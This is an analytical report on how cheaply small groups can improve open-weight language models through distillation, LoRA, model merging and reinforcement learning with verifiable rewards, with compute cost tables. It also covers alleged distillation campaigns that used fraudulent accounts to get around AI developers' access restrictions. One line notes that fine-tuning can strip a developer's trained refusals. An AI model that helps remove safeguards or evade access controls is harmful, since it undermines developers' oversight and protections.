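Alpaca, the first well-known attempt to copy a closed model cheaply, looked better than it was. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released it in March 2023. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 instructions with answers, written by one of its GPT-3.5 models, and then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on them for less than $100. When the team compared the two models' answers blind, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and OpenAI's model won 89.

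Two months later Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on different amounts of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, these models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied data covered heavily. They learned to write fluent, confident, well-organised answers, and the raters often didn't notice that the content was wrong. Adding more copied data of the same kind hardly helped, but starting from a better base model helped a lot.

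These students had learned mostly from ordinary chat answers. A short answer to a difficult mathematics problem may be just a number, which gives a student very little to imitate. Written-out reasoning on the same problem can run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and corrections. Mathematics problems also have right answers, so a fluent style doesn't improve a student's score.

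*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known test. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to produce a strong teacher. An experimental version, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded correct answers in the required format. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek developed R1 itself in several more stages, then fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples of R1's output. These smaller models received no reinforcement learning.

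The table combines scores that Epoch AI lists for R1 and its Qwen students with scores from Muennighoff and colleagues for s1 and the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. AIME is an American math competition for strong high-school students, and MATH is a set of competition problems of varying difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, on which specialists with doctorates scored about 70%.

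| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| s1, trained on 1,000 Gemini examples | 32 billion | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
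| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, without either | 32 billion | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |

The largest R1 student closed about 86% of the gap between the ordinary Qwen model and R1 on AIME, and about 58% on GPQA. This is far better than Gudibande and colleagues found, and both tests have checkable answers. GPQA depends more on knowing science, which could explain why the student closed less of the gap there.

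The smallest student did much worse on GPQA than its raw score suggests. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. R1 beat guessing by 46.5 points, the 32-billion-parameter student by 37 and the 1.5-billion-parameter one by only 9. Guessing hardly affects AIME scores, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But the 2024 set has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points and small differences between models mean little.

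Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, found a similar effect with Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10% on AIME before training on R1's output and 50.4% afterwards. That was more than twice the score of the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost nine times larger.

The s1 result is harder to interpret. Training on a thousand examples raised the student's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with the teacher's 60.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues raised it to 56.7% by changing the surrounding software to make the model continue whenever it tried to stop thinking early, which needs no further training. A thousand worked problems can't contain much mathematics, and the student could already solve 84% of the MATH problems before this training. It therefore probably knew most of what it needed and learned mainly to work at greater length and check itself.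 If so, s1 brought out an ability that Alibaba had already paid to develop, which agrees with the conclusion of Gudibande and colleagues that the base model matters most.

### Who paid for the student

Distillation itself takes little compute, but that figure leaves out two much larger amounts. Epoch AI notes that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. By the formula for training compute, training a student with 32 billion parameters on those tokens once takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But the student started from a Qwen2.5 base model, which Alibaba says it trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that earlier training took 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

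| Work | Who paid | Training or running compute (FLOP) | Cost in H100 time at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student's base model | Alibaba | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | $7.5 million |
| Training the teacher, R1 | DeepSeek | 4 × 10²⁴ | $8.6 million |
| Generating 4 billion tokens with R1 | whoever distils | 3 × 10²⁰ | $640 |
| Training the student on them | whoever distils | 8 × 10²⁰ | $1,700 |

The group that distils pays about $2,300, while the two companies have already spent about $16 million, roughly 7,000 times as much. As with the earlier estimates, both real costs would be higher. Even a group with $1 million could afford only about an eighth of the compute Alibaba used for the base model, so without open weights it would have no student model worth training.

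Leaving out the compute used to train the earlier models can make distillation look like a low-compute substitute for training. Wani and colleagues calculate that creating a distilled model with 8 billion parameters takes 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while training Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of that size, takes 1.7 × 10²⁴, and they conclude that distillation is more than 2,000 times as efficient. But DeepSeek built the distilled model on Qwen3-8B, which it could do only after Alibaba had used 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train that model. Distillation added about 0.05% to that amount.

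Some of their inputs are also doubtful, though the errors partly cancel out. They count all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters, but only 37 billion are used for each token, so they overstate the teacher's compute about eighteenfold. On the other hand, they assume that the 800,000 examples average 750 tokens each, whereas Epoch AI's total of 4 billion tokens works out to 5,000 per example. With both figures changed, distillation takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

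Busbridge and colleagues made the most systematic study of when distillation saves compute. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will model text. In simplified form, they count the cost as:

total cost = training the student + running the teacher to produce its predictions + training the teacher

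When a group distils from an existing model, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training on plain text does as well. If the group must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training always gives the better model. So distillation saves a small group money mainly because someone else has paid for the teacher.

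The accounting also applies to a group that buys text from an API, but these results don't transfer directly. The students in the study were trained from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities, and Busbridge and colleagues measured how well the students predicted ordinary English web text, not how well they solved problems.

### What the student doesn't get

R1's students lost more ability the smaller they were, and even unlimited text from the teacher might not have fixed that. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher helps a given student only up to a point, after which a better teacher produces a worse student. They call this the capacity gap. It arises because a stronger teacher's probabilities are harder for the student to match. The gap depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student can learn, not only on how much larger the teacher is.

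A small group therefore can't assume that the newest frontier model is the best teacher for the student it can run. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. In some runs by Busbridge and colleagues, the student outperformed its teacher, but they relate this to strong students learning from weaker teachers. A small group that distils from a frontier model has a student weaker than its teacher.

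How much ability seems to have passed also depends on the test, and multiple-choice questions can make a student model look much closer to its teacher than it is. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes on a large Qwen3 model's answers to the same prompts, either with written-out reasoning or without it. After training on 1.3 million general examples with reasoning, the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored within about five points of its teacher on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, it was 10 points behind in general subjects and 17 points behind in mathematics.

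Including reasoning made the training text 5 to 20 times longer, so the same compute could instead have trained a larger student on short answers. Boizard and colleagues found that the larger student usually did better. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and mainly in students with at least 7 billion parameters. Training first on short answers and then on reasoning, with reasoning making up a quarter to a half of the examples, gave most of the improvement with much less compute. A small group that can choose among open base models should therefore often put its money into a larger student before longer examples.

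A student that learns one subject from its teacher can lose ability in others. Boizard and colleagues also trained students on 300,000 mathematics examples only. The smallest student scored 8% on open-ended general tasks after training on answers with reasoning, against 32% after training on short answers. The damage was smaller in larger students, and was less than two points in the student with 14 billion parameters. Because short answers to the same kind of problems did no such harm, Boizard and colleagues attribute the damage to the reasoning format and not to the mathematics.

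Estimates of the compute that distillation saves vary with the benchmark for the same reason. When Epoch AI compared R1's students with ordinary models, distillation appeared to save a factor of several in training compute on GPQA and a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. The second figure reflects MATH more than general ability. Epoch AI looked for broader evidence and found little. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved. Epoch AI also takes OpenAI's mini models to be distilled. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only 56% of direct comparisons, but human preference also made the 2023 students look so good, and the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

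A student trained only on examples also misses the reinforcement learning that made its teacher good. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a laboratory that distils still has to build practice tasks and run that stage itself. This matters most for work with many steps and tools, where the student will face situations the teacher's examples don't cover.

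Distillation can be enough for a narrow task. In *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models*, Chan, Nanni and colleagues (2025) set out to build a model that could run on an organisation's own computers and answer questions about medical conditions from the British health service's web pages. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on R1's reasoning about those pages, and report that the result approached frontier models on this task. Training the final 32-billion-parameter version took about 80 hours of chip time. The whole project took about 3,700 hours, most of it for experiments with model sizes and methods. Even at the H100 price, that comes to about $11,000, which a small group could afford. The result covers only one task, though, and in that task the model is given the relevant documents.

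### The alleged campaigns against American models

The most prominent claims about distillation concern organisations much larger than the small groups this report considers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models on its outputs (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

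The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

The US government made a broader accusation in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic accused. The agencies claim that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data from other companies' models.

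The last point is sound in principle, whatever DeepSeek did, since the cost of training a student model doesn't include the cost of training its teacher. The claim about the "core" needs much stronger evidence. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which surprised people when it came out in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates they give still don't fit.

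DeepSeek's own account also suggests that copying was not the main source of R1's reasoning ability. The company reports that R1-Zero made its large gain on AIME with no worked examples at that stage, only rewards for its own attempts. DeepSeek has an interest in saying so, and the base model could still have learned from other companies' outputs earlier. But if the account is right, a large part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

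The more recent accusations centre on Moonshot. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that it used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the open model it released in July 2026. American officials had already made similar claims in July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. OpenAI followed on 30 September, accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

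The timing makes it doubtful that this campaign did much for K3. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI traced the campaign, which sought its models' hidden reasoning, back to 1 July and saw up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July, so anything collected on 24 and 25 July could have helped only a later model. OpenAI linked a core of those involved to Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone belonged to the same group.

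In late October, news reports alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* traces these claims to anonymous sources and says nobody had independently published server logs, account records or training data to support them. It adds that similar answers from two models don't prove that one trained on the other, and that Moonshot has previously denied using distillation to develop its models.

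The Chinese government rejects the accusations. An embassy spokesperson called the September advisory a "deliberate attack" on the Chinese AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The six companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment.

American companies, like Chinese ones, are said to train on competitors' outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's claim that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Many developers evidently think other companies'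 outputs are worth having, but these reports don't show how much those outputs improve a model.

Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude don't show how much ability passed to other companies' models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times as much text as it takes to distil R1. Epoch agrees with Lambert that this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, DeepSeek got only a little over a billion tokens. But s1 gained a lot from 1,000 examples, so DeepSeek's exchanges may still have mattered.

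Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, and that laboratories also collect outputs to create practice tasks. These alleged uses differ from ordinary copying because they help with reinforcement learning, which imitation leaves out. Measuring the total benefit would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and only the accused laboratories could do that.

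Anthropic, which supports restricting chip exports to China, argues that distillation on this scale strengthens the case for doing so because it requires advanced chips. Plain imitation takes too little compute to support this argument. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about $41,000 of H100 time. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning and for training the base model, which take much more compute.

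None of the accused laboratories is a small group, and Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies. MiniMax's 100 billion tokens would cost about $1.5 million at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's early 2025 price of $15 per million tokens, so a well-funded small group could pay for that much text if the developer allowed it. But the laboratories could also train their own base models and run large-scale reinforcement learning, which a small group can't afford.

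## What can be added to a model whose weights are public

A small group that distils a frontier model needs a student that already has some ability, which in practice means a model with open weights. The group can also improve such a model in ways other than training it on a teacher's answers. Because the group has the weights, it can change any of them without asking the developer, and the cheapest changes cost a few dollars. Researchers disagree about whether such changes can give a model new abilities or only make better use of those it already had.

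### Ways to change the weights

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. For each one, the chips must hold its current value, a gradient (the direction and size of the latest correction) and usually running averages of earlier gradients. Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B therefore takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about eight bytes per parameter, compared with two for the weights alone at the usual precision.

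Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs far less. Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, and full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W separately. With LoRA, the builder freezes W and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, writes the adapted matrix as:

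W′ = W + BA

If W has k rows and d columns, then B has k rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The builder chooses the rank, r, which is usually small. Training adjusts r × (d + k) numbers instead of k × d. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096), or about 65,500 numbers, which is 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million entries.

LoRA can't make every possible change to a weight matrix. At rank 1, every row of the update BA is a multiple of a single row, while at rank 8 each row can combine the same eight rows. Rank 8 is often enough to teach a model a format or a narrow task, but is less likely to be enough for a large body of new knowledge.

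LoRA reduces the memory needed for training more than the arithmetic. Ordinary training takes six operations per parameter for each token, two of which calculate how each weight should change. LoRA skips nearly all of that calculation, so about four operations remain. The chips also don't have to store gradients and running averages for the frozen weights, and a variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing those weights at 4 bits each instead of 16. After training, the builder can permanently add BA to W, so the adapted model takes no more computation or memory to run than the original.

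Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples, only tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming problems with tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In one common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

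advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of +2.6 and each failure has −0.4. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

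Builders can also merge models. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base have matrices of the same shape, so a builder can average them number by number. If the base weights are W, and training added M to one version and C to the other, the average is W + (M + C)/2. The merged model may keep much of what each version learned. Merging takes almost no compute, but changes that help separately can interfere with each other, so the builder has to test several mixtures.

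A builder can enlarge a model by copying some of its layers and inserting the copies, which adds parameters but no knowledge. The larger model needs more training before it can use the added parameters, and anything it gains comes from that training. Enlarging a model from 10 billion to 15 billion parameters and training it on another 50 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $10,000 of H100 time. Merging models can only combine what they have already learned.

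Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into a model.

### Running a model with a trillion parameters

A builder has to be able to run the model too, both to use it and, in reinforcement learning, to generate the attempts. The weights must fit in the chips' memory, and the space they take is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
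|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Qwen-based R1 student | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 685 billion | 1,370 GB | 685 GB | 343 GB |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up 500 GB of that. The other 140 GB has to hold the intermediate results for the text the model is processing, which take up more space as the text gets longer and more people use the model at once. Storing each weight in fewer bits also makes it less precise, and at 4 bits this can make the model's output somewhat worse.

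R1 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different ones.

Eight H100s rent for $24 an hour, so a person could run a trillion-parameter model for an evening for about $100, and a start-up could run one all year for about $210,000. Full fine-tuning of a model that size, at eight bytes per parameter, takes 8 terabytes of memory, or a hundred H100s, which cost about $50,000 to rent for a week. With LoRA and 4-bit frozen weights, one or two eight-chip servers could plausibly be enough. Keeping a hundred chips working together takes skilled engineers, but a well-funded small group can afford the hardware for even the largest open models.

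### What small builders have made

One of the most carefully measured cases comes from wildlife monitoring, where conservationists use software to name the species in photographs that camera traps take of passing animals. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) started from DeepFaune, an open classifier from a consortium of more than 50 French partners. DeepFaune labels every squirrel "squirrel", but conservationists in Britain need to distinguish red squirrels, which the law protects, from grey ones, which it treats as invasive.

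Fergus replaced DeepFaune's final layer with one for 28 British classes and trained only that layer. He then trained it together with the last four of the network's 24 main blocks. Training used 42,719 cropped images and took 48 minutes on a single workstation chip. On 20,212 test images from a citizen-science project, the adapted model gave the exact species, or correctly reported an empty frame, 88.8% of the time. The latest DeepFaune scored 56.5% and Google's SpeciesNet, trained on more than 65 million images, scored 59.0%.

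Most of that lead came from the names the models used for animals. When Fergus accepted "squirrel" for either kind of squirrel, and similarly broad labels for other animals, DeepFaune scored 91.4% and his model still scored 88.8%. So fine-tuning taught the model which names to use but didn't make it better at recognising animals overall. The test set had only three photographs of red squirrels, and the model labelled all of them grey, which is the mistake that matters most to a conservationist using a trap.

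The latest DeepFaune had a newer base than the version Fergus had adapted, so he repeated the training on the newer base with the same images and settings. This took 107 minutes and raised accuracy to 90.6%, within a point of DeepFaune's score under the looser marking, whereas using ten times as many training images made no detectable difference. Fergus concludes that small teams can follow the frontier quickly and cheaply but "are unlikely to lead it". The evidence that the newer base is better is not conclusive, because its advantage disappeared on a smaller test set from contributors whose photographs didn't overlap with his training images. But his conclusion describes a small builder's position well, because his largest measured improvement in recognising animals came from a base that someone else had trained.

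Cersosimo worked with language models small enough for almost anyone to run. He wrote a benchmark of 1,085 multiple-choice questions on simple office-like tasks, such as extracting email addresses or sorting messages by urgency. He then trained several open models on 80% of the questions, using LoRA-style methods suited to a single modest Nvidia L4 chip. After training, the best model, Alibaba's Qwen Coder with 3 billion parameters, answered 29 more of the 108 held-out questions correctly than before, a gain of about 27 percentage points. A model with 135 million parameters answered only six more correctly.

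The held-out questions were very similar to the training questions, because a script had generated all 1,085 from 158 question stems. The result shows that a small model can learn a fixed set of office tasks for very little money, but not that it would handle an unfamiliar task any better.

The table sets these two cases beside two from the work on distillation.

| Project | Starting point | Compute | Result |
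|---|---|---|---|
| British wildlife classifier (Fergus) | DeepFaune, on a newer base | 107 minutes on one chip | 90.6% exact-species accuracy |
| Structured office tasks (Cersosimo) | Qwen Coder, 3 billion parameters | One L4-class chip | 29 more correct answers out of 108 |
| Health questions (Chan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, and R1's outputs | About $11,000, including experiments | Close to frontier models on this task |
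| s1 (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, and Gemini's outputs | About $20 for the final run | 26.7% to 50.0% on competition mathematics |

All four projects are within a small group's budget, so their results are direct evidence of what such groups can do. The first three each produced a useful tool for one job. Only s1 improved something like general reasoning, though it probably drew on mathematics that Alibaba had already taught the model.

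### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If fine-tuning mostly redirects what a model has learned, reinforcement learning looks like the best chance of going further, because the model can discover solutions that nobody showed it. Game-playing programs learned to beat the best human players this way. It is hard to tell from ordinary scores whether language models also discover new solutions, because a model's score rises sharply when it goes from solving problems once in a hundred attempts to solving them every time, even though it could already solve them.

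Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving each model many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256. If reinforcement learning adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model however many attempts both get. If it only makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

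Yue and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning, using tests of mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions were clearly better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of hard quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

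Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but in 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both at least once, while the trained model would solve only the first.

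A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in an easier mathematics set. The model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing is almost impossible because the answer must pass a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports it again in models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters.

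By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved substantially more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, so it had learned to solve problems that the base very rarely solved. This is only one distilled model, but the comparison is better evidence than an ordinary benchmark score that a student model can gain new abilities from its teacher.

### What the replies found

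Some of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) say a model lacks an ability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, and they argue that reinforcement learning can add the missing ability by making individual steps more reliable. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. At 70% per step, the probability is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

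The researchers tested this on four invented algebraic systems, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. They trained the models only on single operations, then tested them on problems that needed two to five. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse, because the training rewards average performance and can improve results on one kind of problem while worsening them on another.

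Wang and colleagues treat the problem with a 0.24% success rate as one the base model can't solve. But at that rate the base model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000, so on Yue and colleagues' view it could already solve the problem. This disagreement matters less for longer tasks. On a ten-step task, training raises the chance of success from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 35. Nobody would sample a model 170,000 times for one answer, especially if a person had to check each attempt, so in practice the trained model can do something the base model couldn't.

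Other researchers accept Yue and colleagues' measure but reply that it hides real gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked individual problems while they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

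Chen and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 is almost 100%. More practice on that problem can't widen the range of problems the model solves, but it can still make the model rely on fewer kinds of solution. They therefore trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Their method gives each wrong answer a score of −1 without comparing it with the other attempts, so the model can still learn from these problems by becoming less likely to repeat its mistakes. On difficult benchmarks, the trained model solved more problems in 256 attempts than the base model did.

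Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, expect longer training to help. They argue that early in training, a model mostly repeats solutions that already work and seldom tries a better but rarer one, so the rarer one's probability hardly changes. Once the familiar solutions are close to their maximum probability, the model has little more to gain from them, and an occasional success with the rare solution can make it more likely. They support this with mathematical analysis, a toy example and experiments with a modified training method.

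In Chen and colleagues' ordinary runs, first-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. So a small group that pays for more of the same training may get a model that can solve a narrower range of problems. The choice of training problems seems to matter more than the length of training.

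A model might also gain new abilities by combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models good at separate mathematical skills, often scoring above 69%, but the models did not reliably combine them. In most settings, they still scored near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy.

Training directly on combined problems works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then testing them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78% compared with 58%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable on longer chains, but the base models may already have been able to solve them occasionally.

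Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers the most useful way to reconcile these results. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do:

- If it knows the steps and sometimes produces a whole solution, reinforcement learning can make that solution reliable.
- If it knows the steps but almost never puts them together, it may get no reward to learn from. It then needs easier combinations to practise on, or some worked examples.
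- If it lacks the steps, it needs new training data or a teacher first.

In Qu's experiments with three small language models on artificial tasks, some models could reliably carry out every step but still failed to improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After they were given a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps, reinforcement learning improved them substantially. This fits the advantage formula, which gives no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. However, the steps are easy to identify in artificial tasks, and a builder may not know which steps a real task needs.

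A small group can at least check whether its model ever succeeds before paying for training. Making 256 attempts at each of 100 problems, with 1,000 tokens per attempt, takes 25.6 million tokens. That costs about $9 at 35 cents per million tokens, the top of Ornn's range for running open models.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weights move in nearly straight lines during this training, mostly strengthening ways of reasoning that dominate from its earliest stages. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed what models wrote but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally. Both support the view that reinforcement learning draws out existing ability, but they cover only current methods, and the second covers only arithmetic.

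*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reward alone only makes some of a model's existing behaviour more common, and that new ability comes from combining reward with search, tools, interaction or new information. Yue and colleagues also suggest that models may need to interact with an environment over many turns to gain abilities their base models lack. Frontier developers may train models this way far more than the academic experiments did.

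The experiments also used very little compute by frontier standards. Chen and colleagues' run made about 1.2 million attempts, if their training set had the standard 7,500 problems. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, generating the attempts and training on them takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or $150 of H100 time, although the real cost would be higher because chips generate text inefficiently. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took one-fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. If the estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 includes a similar stage, that stage took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as Chen and colleagues' run.

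The academic results are therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI or DeepSeek can achieve with reinforcement learning, but good evidence about what small groups can achieve, because they come from runs that small groups can afford. For these groups, reinforcement learning is mainly a cheap way to make a model reliable at things it already does occasionally. It can sometimes extend what a model can do, if the builder chooses the training problems well. A group with a few million dollars could pay about $1.4 million for a single run on R1-Zero's scale, but would have little left for the failed experiments that normally come first. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so frontier runs are probably much larger now.

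### The chain of reuse

Since a small group adds comparatively little, the quality of its model depends mostly on the model it starts from, which may already include the work of several developers. DeepCoder-14B, a programming model from 2025, was built by three teams in turn. Alibaba trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and published the weights. DeepSeek fine-tuned that model on R1's outputs and published the result. A third team then improved it with reinforcement learning on programming problems and advertised DeepCoder as on the level of OpenAI's o3-mini.

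Yue and colleagues also tested DeepCoder and found that, as in mathematics, the final training stage made the model more reliable but didn't widen the range of problems it could solve. Most of DeepCoder's ability therefore came from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

An open model can also be built partly from a closed one. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write training text for phi-4, a smaller model with open weights. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, which it calls a relatively extreme case. OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's weights, but anyone who fine-tunes phi-4 builds partly on GPT-4o. If American officials are right that Moonshot used Claude's outputs to train Kimi K3, people who adapt K3 also benefit from Anthropic's spending.

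Start-ups with far more money than a small group also use Chinese open models. The American company Thinking Machines, for example, reportedly used Kimi K2.5. Ability can therefore pass from an American laboratory to a Chinese one and back to an American start-up, although nobody has measured how much is lost at each step.

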